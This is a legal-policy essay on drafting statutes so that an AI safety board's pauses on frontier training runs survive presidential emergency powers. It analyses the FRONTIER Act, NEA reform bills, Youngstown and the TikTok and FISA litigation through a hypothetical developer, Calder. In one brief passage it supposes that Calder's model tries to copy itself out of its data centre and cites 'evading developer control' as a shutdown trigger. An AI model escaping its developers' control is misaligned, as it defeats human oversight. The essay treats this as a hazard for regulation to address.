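Committee votes have not been the obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2019 bill passed its Senate committee by voice vote and had 18 Republican cosponsors. ProPublica's record of the bill ends on 18 November 2019, when the bill went on the Senate calendar. A coalition of advocacy groups then wrote to Senate leaders asking for a vote (R Street Institute, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*), but the bill never got one.

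In 2024 the reformers ran short of time. On 18 September the Senate committee approved the REPUBLIC Act, with only Senator Hawley against, and the House transportation committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act by unanimous consent. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, two more House committees also had jurisdiction over the House bill. The Senate committee filed its report on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills died.

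The 2026 bill faces the same deadline, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The text of the REPUBLIC Act is also before the House as part of a larger bill, H.R. 5220. To become law, either bill would need a president to sign away some of his own powers, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Supporters of an AI board should not count on the reform being in place before the board is created.

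### What could happen to the board in 30 days

Suppose the ARTICLE ONE Act were already law when the president ordered Calder to resume. Calder was halfway through its run and might be able to finish it in 30 days. In that time the government could also copy the model, install it on military systems and begin using it for research. If Congress then declined to approve the emergency, the order would lapse and the board's pause would apply again, but the run might already be over.

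The 2026 bill would also make it harder for Congress to end an emergency early. The NEA now has a fast track for resolutions that end an emergency, and the bill would keep it only for emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone. Ending any other emergency before its 30 days or its approved year ran out would take an ordinary act of Congress, subject to both a filibuster and a veto.

The board also could not count on Congress to reject a declaration. In an estimate printed in the Senate committee's report, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies. Congress would probably be quick to approve one declared because a rival was close to AGI. The president could then issue further orders under that emergency for a year. If a new order named an emergency law for the first time, the president could use that law for 30 days without another vote.

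A different bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 3908 (2025), would extend the first window to 20 days on which each house sits. An emergency declared just before the August recess could then run well into the autumn.

The reform's larger gap is that it would not cover powers that need no emergency declaration. It would leave ECRA untouched, and of the DPA powers described earlier, it would affect only the waiver of limits on directing investment. A president who wanted to avoid Congress could give Calder a DPA order without declaring an emergency.

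The REPUBLIC Act as introduced contained a mechanism that suits the board better, in a part unrelated to technology. It would have barred presidents from using the Insurrection Act, which allows them to deploy troops inside the country, "unless Congress first enacts legislation approving such use". The committee dropped that part, but requiring approval first is right for decisions that no one can reverse. If Congress had to vote before work resumed, a refusal would leave the model untrained. The requirement would also delay work by days or weeks, possibly during a real crisis.

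## The case for a single emergency procedure in the AI statute

Another approach is to accept that an emergency may sometimes justify lifting a pause, and to put the only lawful way of lifting it in the AI statute. Drafters would use an exclusivity clause, which makes one procedure the only way to take a given kind of action. Congress included one in its 1978 law on foreign-intelligence surveillance, and six members of the House proposed one for frontier AI in July 2026.

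An exclusivity clause is attractive because it regulates the action itself, whatever law is used to justify it. If only one procedure can lift a pause, it doesn't matter whether the president has declared an emergency, or whether the president's lawyers cite IEEPA, the DPA, ECRA or a statute the drafters had never heard of.

A broadly worded exclusion clause can serve some of the same purposes, but it leaves the president no lawful way to act, which may be a mistake. A president who is convinced that the country is in danger, and whose lawyers say there is no lawful option, may act anyway and leave the lawyers to find a justification afterwards. If the statute offers a procedure that takes ten days and requires a written explanation, the lawyers have a good reason to recommend it. A judge would also have the simpler question of whether the president followed the procedure.

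The drawback is that the statute would then give a president authority to override the board, which the president would otherwise have to look for elsewhere. If the procedure's requirements are easy to meet, the board would be better off without the procedure.

### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

The most detailed draft of such a procedure is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as the core of a larger draft, with an emergency authority but without the larger draft's sections on the workforce and research.

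Section 8 covers orders that stop a developer's work, but a board mainly needs protection from orders that restart it. The board's drafters can therefore use the section as a source of individual provisions.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

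- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" adds less than one might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm does not. On a literal reading, a model that might help someone build a pathogen in three years presents that risk today. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the emergency proposals that California and members of Congress released in November for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act at least quantifies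 the harm, though not its probability.

If drafters reused this test for lifting a pause, a president could meet it far too easily, because almost any intelligence report that a rival was gaining ground would make some catastrophe foreseeable.

The Secretary's finding must be in writing and give the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment that applies them must accompany the finding. A Secretary can therefore avoid this requirement by publishing no methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Because the Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, the consultation is hardly an independent check.

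### From a provisional order to a final one

Before making the full finding, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" of the risk. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary may skip that step if the danger is too close to allow it, but must explain why in writing.

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law and no board exists. The Secretary learns that Calder's model has tried to copy itself out of the data centre and orders the company to stop.

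| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order on Calder, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for Calder to request an expedited hearing, which it does |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule on it |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, with the full written finding |
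| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed on this day without a final order |
| 47 | Deadline for sending Congress the final order |
| 134 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The Secretary may renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal. A pause could therefore last for years, though the Secretary would have to justify it about four times a year.

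Once Calder has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must rule before he can issue a final order, and he can issue one only while the provisional order is in force. If he has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses and he can no longer make it final. He also can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

Calder can shorten the process by applying early. The provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling if that comes before day 45. An application on day 1 would require a ruling by day 31, so the order would lapse by day 38.

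The ban on repeat orders would be worth copying. The ARTICLE ONE Act bars declaring another emergency over "the same circumstances", but this ban is more precise because it requires comparing the new facts with those behind the earlier order. A new intelligence estimate might still count as a material difference, so a board's version should define whether it does.

The order would also be hard to evade. It binds Calder's affiliates and successors, and it covers versions of the model that Calder has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers a new model that Calder trains largely on the old one's outputs. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. A board's pauses would need similar penalties, because a company close to finishing a valuable model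 might treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business.

Congress has a smaller role than it would under the emergency reforms. Within three days of each order or renewal, its commerce and judiciary committees receive the order, the reasons and any technical assessment. They also receive a report on all the orders twice a year, but they do not vote on anything.

### What the courts could review

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, unless the challenger argued that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violated the Constitution. A developer that disputed only the facts would have to wait for the final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45 and never issued a final one, no court would rule on the facts.

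Before a final order, a developer that disputes the facts can turn only to the Secretary. It can ask him to rescind his order, and he must answer within 14 days. It can also request the expedited hearing, where he must hand over the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary decides the rescission request, picks the hearing officer and makes the final ruling, so Calder would be asking him to reverse his own decision either way.

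After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have ten days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit.

This tradeoff is defensible for an order to stop work. A developer who pauses a training run for 45 days loses time and money but can resume it afterwards. If a judge ruled early and misjudged the danger, the mistake could be much harder to correct.

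### The exclusivity clause

Under subsection 8(l), any federal department, officer or employee, "including the President", may limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. The subsection covers any action whose purpose or effect is "suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" development, deployment or internal use.

Naming the president in the clause is wise because government lawyers could not then argue that it binds only the departments. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court declined to treat the president as an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act because Congress had not expressly included him.

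Under the express-reference rule that follows, no other law authorizes such an action unless it refers to section 8. As *Dorsey* shows, a later Congress could still override the clause by implication. The rule should work well against existing laws, because section 8 would be newer and its meaning plain. A president could not use the DPA's broad wording from 1950 to order a safety shutdown that skipped the finding, the hearing and the notice to Congress.

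If someone ignores the clause, the government can't enforce the resulting action, and the developer can ask the court in Washington to declare it unlawful or block it. Many statutory limits on the executive leave a court to work out the remedy, but this clause specifies it, so the developer doesn't have to argue over what the remedy should be.

A second bill shows how much the express-reference rule could matter. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week. It would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National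 Intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as separate laws and the Kill Switch Act did not mention section 8, a shutdown order from Homeland Security would appear unenforceable. A court might still give effect to the newer law, on the grounds that Congress could not have meant to create a power and cancel it, but a developer facing a dangerous model would not want to litigate the question.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues note that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the new one by early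 December. The clause described here is the July wording, so it is worth checking that the revision keeps it before citing it as a live proposal.

### Orders the clause would miss

Subsection 8(l) covers only actions that limit a developer's work. The president could still use the DPA to order Calder to resume its run, which is the order that matters most to a board, or to waive the board's requirements, because the order compels work and the waiver permits it.

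The clause protects developers from the government, which is a different aim from protecting a regulator from the president. Developers have their own reasons to want this protection. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks.

The remedies also depend on the developer opposing the order. Like the hearing rights in the REPUBLIC Act, they would do nothing if Calder wanted to resume its run. A board statute should forbid the developer to carry out such an order and also let the board itself go to court.

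Even among orders that restrict developers, 8(l) covers only those that the government bases, wholly or in substantial part, on imminent catastrophic risk. An official could cut off a model because foreign spies might copy it, or because its maker was an unreliable supplier, and argue that section 8 did not apply. Whether the clause would have stopped June's export controls on Anthropic's models depends on the same argument. To avoid this problem, a board clause should cover every order that has the effect of lifting a pause, whatever reason the government gives.

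The bill's definitions narrow the clause further. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, outside both the emergency power and the exclusivity clause. The definition also refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computing, so it is unclear whether it covers a run that is only half finished. The definition of a developer helps a little, because it includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model. A board statute should refer to planned computing power, or a developer could argue that the board has no jurisdiction until the run is nearly over.

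### Government projects and the Secretary's loyalty

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That exception is understandable in a bill about private companies, since few members of Congress would want the Commerce Secretary to shut down a Pentagon system. But it would also exclude the risks from a centralized government AGI project like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, so the Secretary could not issue an order against a government training run, however dangerous it became.

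The exception might even cover Calder. If the government ordered the finished model under a DPA contract, its lawyers could argue that the run had become federal activity. Calder's opponents would answer that the activity must be "lawful", but the dispute would itself be about whether the order was lawful.

An emergency order also might not apply to government agencies. It binds the developer, its affiliates and any other "person" who knowingly acts with them, but courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. A military agency that already had a copy of Calder's model could argue that the order didn't apply to it. A board statute should name federal agencies and their contractors among those it binds.

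The bigger problem is the Secretary's dependence on the president. Subsection 8(l) prevents the president from bypassing the Commerce Department, so every order needs the Secretary's written finding. This gives some protection against an arbitrary shutdown but almost none to a pause that the president dislikes, because the Secretary can rescind the order or let it lapse. The bill lists the cases in which the Secretary must rescind an order, but it does not expressly forbid rescission in other cases. If he rescinded a final order, he would have to publish his reasons and notify Congress within seven days. Only the developer has an explicit right to apply to him about the order, and it would welcome the rescission.

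### Lifting a pause takes a different procedure

Section 8 lets the Secretary act before hearing the developer. For an order that restarts a run, the hearing should come first, because Calder could otherwise finish its model before a hearing on day 40.

The president would first send a written finding to the board and to Congress. The finding should have to explain why the particular run would help with the particular emergency, and why the safety measures the board had asked for could not be in place in time. The pause would stay in effect while the board heard the evidence, in secret if necessary, and work would resume only after a decision to lift the pause.

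A ten-day hearing would delay the president less than it might appear to. Training takes weeks or months, so the hearing would postpone the finished model by ten days at most. When hours count, as in a cyberattack on a power grid, the government would need a model that already exists. The statute could set a much shorter deadline for requests to use existing models, since a deadline long enough to review a training run would be too slow for a cyberattack. It could also limit the permission to the stated use.

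The statute should also make the pause the default. When an order under section 8 expires, the developer may resume work. If a board's pauses expired the same way, a president could end one by keeping the board short of members until the renewal date passed. An emergency permission to work should expire, and the pause should then resume without a vote.

Most of the other bills before Congress focus on the power to halt AI models. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" to halt models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Targeted News Service reports that the bill's sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue halting orders almost immediately,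 while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. That timing is sensible for a power to halt models, but a board statute should not bring a power to lift pauses into force that early, because the president would then have an override before the board had members or rules.

The MONITOR Act would take the default further by requiring a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government did nothing, the model would stay off the market. That helps a regulator facing an impatient president, but only at release. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would give a board the same advantage before training and before internal use.

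### The Atomic Energy Act's division of powers

Section 108 of an older law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, comes closer to what a board needs. When Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the nuclear regulator may suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a licensed plant to operate, if it judges that the common defence and security require it. The government must pay compensation for damage caused by taking the material or running the plant.

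Unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, this section covers orders to work as well as orders to stop. It also has Congress declare the emergency and the regulator decide how to respond, so the president makes neither decision. In the Calder case, Congress would have to declare an emergency over the rival state's progress. The board, which would already know why it had paused the run, would then decide whether national defence required the run to continue, and on what conditions.

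The weakness of this model is that Congress acts slowly. It has not declared war since 1942, and presidents now declare national emergencies under the NEA. A board statute that borrowed this model would need to guarantee a vote within days, with time limits like those in the ARTICLE ONE Act. It should also specify that a president's declaration does not count, or government lawyers will argue that Congress, by passing the NEA, agreed in advance to let the president declare emergencies on its behalf.

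Even with a fast vote, the board could hear the evidence and refuse to lift the pause. A president who believed the board was wrong could then lawfully restart the run only by persuading Congress to pass a new law. Drafters who find that unacceptable could let Congress lift the pause by joint resolution after the board's refusal, on the same short timetable. The president still would not make the final decision, but a frightened majority could restart the run against the advice of the only people who had examined the model.

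## The case against binding the president in an emergency

The clauses above assume that a president's emergency powers come from Congress, which can withhold them. Some lawyers reject that assumption, and others think it makes little difference in practice. Luban (2008), in *On the Commander in Chief Power*, finds both objections in the Bush administration's arguments after the September 2001 attacks. The administration held that the other branches "cannot and should not" second-guess the president's decisions as military commander. "Cannot" is a claim about the Constitution, and "should not" is about who handles a crisis well. A drafter could accept either claim without the other, and they lead to different clauses.

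### Powers that no statute can remove

Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and command of the armed forces. Congress cannot take either away by statute, because the Constitution outranks it. Defenders of presidential power conclude that the president always keeps some power to defend the country. On this view, an exclusion clause could stop a president from using IEEPA or the DPA to restart Calder's training run, but not from ordering the restart under Article II.

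The argument is most persuasive when the country's survival is at stake. In the spring of 1861, while Congress was out of session, Lincoln suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a judge review a detention) and raised troops with money Congress had not appropriated. He later asked Congress whether the government should "go to pieces" to avoid violating a single law. If a rival state were about to use AGI to disable American defences, a president could ask the same question about obeying the board's pause.

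The need to act quickly is a much stronger reason not to bind the president during a sudden attack, which might be over before Congress or the board could meet, than during a training run.

### Jackson's three categories

Courts test claims like this with a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

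| What Congress has done | The president's power | When an order to restart Calder's run would belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | Greatest: the president's own powers plus all that Congress can delegate | A statute lets the president lift the pause |
| Neither granted nor denied the authority | Uncertain: a "zone of twilight" in which both may have authority | No statute deals with pauses or with orders to resume work |
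| Expressed or implied a will that the action contradicts | Lowest: the president's own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter | The board's statute forbids anyone to lift the pause |

If the president issued the order even though the board's statute forbade it, the president would probably lose in court. The court would start with the president's constitutional powers and subtract whatever Congress may also control. The president would cite command of the armed forces and the conduct of foreign affairs, but Congress regulates interstate commerce and provides for the armed forces, and Calder is a private company. When Truman seized private plants, he also argued that the military needed what they produced, but Jackson put the seizure in the lowest category of presidential power because it conflicted with laws Congress had already passed.

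The president would have a better case if the armed forces ran the project or were already using the model to defend their networks during an attack. The board would then be interfering with a military operation.

The statute's wording decides which category applies. If the statute did not mention contrary orders, government lawyers would say that the DPA authorized the restart and claim that the president's power was at its greatest. An express prohibition makes that argument much harder, so it is worth including even if Article II leaves the president some power that Congress cannot reach.

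### When a president prevailed against a statute

Presidents can win in the lowest category. In 2002 Congress told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it. President Bush signed the law but objected in a signing statement (a comment issued with a president's signature) that the requirement, if mandatory, would interfere with his constitutional authority over foreign relations. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem that year to American parents, who sued when the embassy refused to put "Israel" in his passport.

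In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for the executive branch. It held that a president may defy a statute only when the president's power over the issue is both "exclusive" and "conclusive," and that the power to recognize foreign states meets that test. *Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb* (2017) describes the ruling as the first in which the Court upheld a president's disregard of a foreign-relations statute. A Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), suggests that the reasoning could help the executive in later disputes with Congress.

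A president racing a rival to AGI could use part of that reasoning. The Court stressed that the country must speak with one voice about which governments it recognizes, and that a president can negotiate in secret. But it also relied on the clause under which the president receives ambassadors, and on a practice that began in the first administration and that Congress had mostly accepted. A president who wanted to restart Calder's run would have no comparable clause or history to cite. The Court added that the president remains subject to Congress's ordinary checks in foreign affairs.

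The State Department followed the president's view throughout the 13-year passport dispute. A president could likewise sign the board's statute while announcing that the board's pauses would be advisory whenever they conflicted with the duties of the commander in chief. In a crisis, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could write an opinion adopting that position. Executive officials generally treat the office's opinions as binding, so they might act on it without waiting for a court.

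The office has made such claims before. According to The New Republic's *The 9/11 Constitution*, it indicated in 2002 that the president could order coercive interrogation, even torture, and that Congress could not limit that authority. The Justice Department argued similarly when it defended warrantless surveillance in 2006, and the attorney general also relied on the president's constitutional powers in 2025 letters to companies about the TikTok law.

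### Two centuries of limits on war powers

Barron and Lederman (2008) reply in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* that such claims are fairly new. They looked for every instance since 1789 in which a president claimed a war power that Congress could not limit, and found no clear claim before the Korean War. Until then, Congress had repeatedly regulated the conduct of war, sometimes during the fighting. Lincoln accepted the limits on detention that Congress set in 1863. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Roosevelt obeyed restrictions on sending troops to Iceland and boats to Britain.

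This history weakens the claim that a commander in chief cannot function under statutory limits. It does not settle the constitutional question, as Barron and Lederman acknowledge, and some presidents probably complied for political reasons.

They concede that Congress cannot give military command to an official whom the president does not control, and that the independence Congress has given the Federal Reserve might be unconstitutional for a military post of similar importance. If the armed forces ran a government AGI project, the president's lawyers could therefore argue that the board had taken over a military decision.

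Drafters could reduce that risk by putting the project in a civilian department. They could also make the board's work resemble a court's, since Barron and Lederman think Congress can let a tribunal judge whether the president has met a standard set by statute. A board that examined a safety case against written criteria would be more like such a tribunal than one with general authority over strategy, though the limits of this exception are unclear.

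The other concession is that a president would have "some basis" for ignoring a restriction when that was actually necessary to preserve the nation. There is also some precedent for acting against a statute while Congress is out of session.

A drafter who accepts the constitutional argument should leave the president a narrow, recorded override. It might cover a sudden attack, require the same written finding as the single emergency procedure, and expire as soon as Congress could vote. The president's lawyers would then have less need to claim unlimited power under Article II.

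Presidents might use the override too readily. Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and Diamond notes that Chief Justice Roberts echoed him in the 2026 tariff ruling. Limiting the override to the use of existing models during an attack would make it harder to extend to other situations.

### Whether law restrains presidents at all

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue that law does little to restrain a president, whatever Article II means, and that politics and public opinion do most of the restraining. Healy's 2011 review of their book *The Executive Unbound* quotes its opening claim that the legally constrained executive is "now a historical curiosity".

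The evidence against binding the president in an emergency comes largely from two crises that Posner and Vermeule compared in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks, Congress authorized military force within a week and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within seven weeks. In the 2008 financial crisis, the House first rejected the Treasury's request for about $700 billion, but Congress approved the core of the plan after markets fell sharply. Both times, the public wanted fast action and legislators knew they understood the problem less well than the executive did.

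Similarly, judges said little about counterterrorism until 2004, and when the Supreme Court ruled against the Bush administration in 2006 and 2008, it did not order anyone's release. If AI policy followed the same course, Congress might waive a pause within days of a frightening intelligence report, and the courts might object only after the model was finished.

Posner and Vermeule argue that presidents are still limited by their need for public trust. Voters cannot easily tell whether a president is using secret information honestly, so a president who wants their trust has to earn it, for example by disclosing information or sharing power with opponents. President Bush claimed the power to defy statutes after 2001 but deferred to Congress in 2008. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change to his loss of popularity and credibility in between, not to differences in the law.

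On this view, a drafter should spend less effort on protective clauses and rely on publicity and elections. The statute could require the board to publish its votes and reasons, with secrets removed, so that a president who overrode a pause would have to explain publicly why the experts were wrong. But the next election might be two years away, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Posner and Vermeule answer that such presidents still care about their place in history, but concern for their legacy is a weak safeguard against an irreversible decision.

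The 2008 crisis also provides the best evidence against them. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq 2012) opens with a White House meeting that September at which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the chairman of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. As the meeting ended, Paulson got down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. He would have had little reason to ask if legal limits did not matter in a crisis.

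Huq adds that Congress restricted the money for moving detainees, which blocked President Obama's plan to empty the Guantánamo Bay prison. During the 2011 fight over the federal debt limit, Obama declined to act without Congress, although Posner and Vermeule had publicly urged him to. Huq concludes that law and politics together restrain presidents and that neither is enough alone. He concedes that law often fails, and worries that the combination is becoming rarer.

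His examples are less reassuring for Calder than they appear. Paulson and Obama needed money or authority that Congress controlled, but a president can order a willing company to resume a run without asking Congress. The examples apply better to a government project, where the statute could forbid spending on work the board had paused.

### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, accepts that officials will break the law in extreme emergencies, but he wants to keep the law strict. His example is police who torture a suspect to find a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, because exceptions made for emergencies tend to spread into ordinary law and outlast the crisis. An official who believed breaking the ban was necessary would have to do it openly and let the public judge.

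If the public rejected the decision, the official might have to resign or face prosecution, a lawsuit or impeachment. The public could also approve it, for instance through a law granting immunity, though the victim might still be entitled to compensation. Gross expects uncertainty about the public's response to make officials hesitate.

A drafter who followed Gross would write no emergency exception into the board's statute. A president who thought the pause would endanger the country would order Calder to resume, admit the order was illegal and ask Congress to approve it afterwards. Future presidents would then have no ready-made override to invoke. For training runs, this is better than an override the president can use alone, because there is usually time to ask Congress first.

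But the approach depends on presidents admitting that they broke the law. Gross himself expects the police in his example to deny the torture or call it legal, and a president with an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel would probably do the same. The threat of punishment is also weaker than when he wrote. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. A sitting president can also pardon officials who carry out an illegal order, though Congress could still impeach the president.

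## Do courts enforce limits on emergency powers?

A protective clause helps the board only if someone, usually a judge, makes the president obey it. Courts have enforced limits on emergency powers in two large disputes since 2020, over TikTok and tariffs. But they did not stop warrantless wiretapping after 2001 or the border wall in 2019.

The wording of the law explains less of the difference than one might expect. Congress wrote an exclusivity clause into its surveillance law, but the government bypassed it for more than five years. The importers won their challenge to the IEEPA tariffs even though IEEPA has no clause about tariffs.

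### How IEEPA's exclusion stopped the TikTok ban

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. He relied on IEEPA and on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology. The Commerce Department published the details on 18 September. App stores would have to drop TikTok at the end of 27 September, and from 12 November American companies would be barred from hosting the app or carrying its traffic.

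IEEPA does not allow the president to regulate, "directly or indirectly", informational materials or personal communications. The government argued that the ban affected only deals between businesses and left users free to post whatever they liked, but no company could lawfully have delivered their videos.

TikTok sued at once, and Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the app-store ban a few hours before it was due to start. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols (2020) relied on the word "indirectly" in the statute, reasoning that cutting off the app's suppliers would stop its users from exchanging films, photographs and news. The government warned that this reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for foreign adversaries to exploit. Nichols saw some merit in the argument but found no support for it in the statute.

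He left the November restrictions for later because they posed no immediate threat. Three people who earned money from TikTok videos then challenged those restrictions in Philadelphia. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked them nationwide on 30 October. When the government warned of an IEEPA-free zone, she replied that Congress itself had created it. She also declined to weigh national security against free expression from scratch, because Congress had already done so when it wrote the exclusion.

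On 7 December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended his own order to all the restrictions. Beetlestone had relied on the ban's effect on users, but Nichols held that a rule regulates something indirectly only if officials are aiming at it. He found that aim in the government's own papers, which described the goals of stopping Chinese propaganda and keeping users' data out of China.

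The difference would matter to a board. Suppose the president orders Calder to deliver a finished model by March, which it can do only by resuming the paused run. Under Beetlestone's approach, an exclusion that covered indirect action would apply to the order. Under Nichols's approach, government lawyers could argue that the order aimed to equip the armed forces and affected the pause only incidentally. A clause that expressly covers any order with the *effect* of lifting a pause removes that argument.

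Even an effect test may not cover remote effects. In a 1991 case that both judges discussed, a businessman argued that restrictions on travel to Cuba indirectly regulated his trade in Cuban posters. The appeals court found the connection too remote. An order giving Calder's data centre priority for electricity might fall outside a board's clause for the same reason.

Because of the rulings, the Commerce Department announced on 17 November that the restrictions would not take effect while the litigation continued. President Biden withdrew the underlying order in June 2021, which also ended the appeals. The evidence therefore consists of preliminary rulings by two trial judges, who had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) called Beetlestone's injunction extraordinary because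 it blocked a president's use of national-security emergency powers. In 2024 Congress itself passed a law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following January.

On 19 September 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) blocked a similar ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, because the app's users had raised serious questions under the First Amendment. They argued that WeChat was effectively the only way for many Chinese speakers in the United States to reach their community. This ruling offers little guidance on exclusion clauses. The TikTok rulings are more useful to the board because both judges based their decisions on the statute and did not decide the constitutional claims.

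### How the government got around the surveillance law

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigators found that presidents of both parties had spied on political opponents and activists. FISA set up a secret court to approve wiretaps of foreign agents inside the United States. An exclusivity clause made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance. Congress also provided for war, allowing the president to wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared it.

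In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to bypass the court. The agency could intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005.

The Justice Department published its defence of the wiretapping programme on 19 January 2006. FISA made it a crime for officials to wiretap "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that Congress had passed such a statute a week after the September 2001 attacks, when it authorized military force against those responsible. That authorization did not mention surveillance, but the department reasoned that it covered intercepting enemy messages because armies have always done so. The department added that if FISA did prohibit the programme, FISA was probably unconstitutional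 to that extent.

The argument was weak because Congress had allowed only 15 days of warrantless wiretapping after a full declaration of war, and was unlikely to have silently allowed unlimited wiretapping through a lesser measure. But someone still had to get a court to rule on it. A group of journalists, lawyers and scholars won before a trial judge in Detroit in August 2006. An appeals court threw out the case the next year for lack of standing, which requires the person suing to have suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had listened to them because the proof was secret.

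Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, had better evidence. In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified document that apparently showed the government had monitored their calls. The courts did not let them use it, so they built their case from public statements. In 2010 a federal judge in San Francisco found the government liable and later awarded two of the lawyers about $20,000 each.

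In August 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. FISA lets victims of unlawful wiretapping sue for damages, but the court held that Congress had not clearly waived sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. As a result, the plaintiffs with the best evidence received nothing, eleven years after the programme began.

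The programme had ended by then. The administration put the surveillance under the FISA court's supervision in January 2007, after Congress, the press and the administration's own lawyers had argued over it for a year. In 2008 Congress strengthened the exclusivity clause. Under the express-reference rule in the new section, 50 U.S.C. 1812, only a law that expressly authorizes electronic surveillance can add an exception, so a general authorization of force would no longer be enough.

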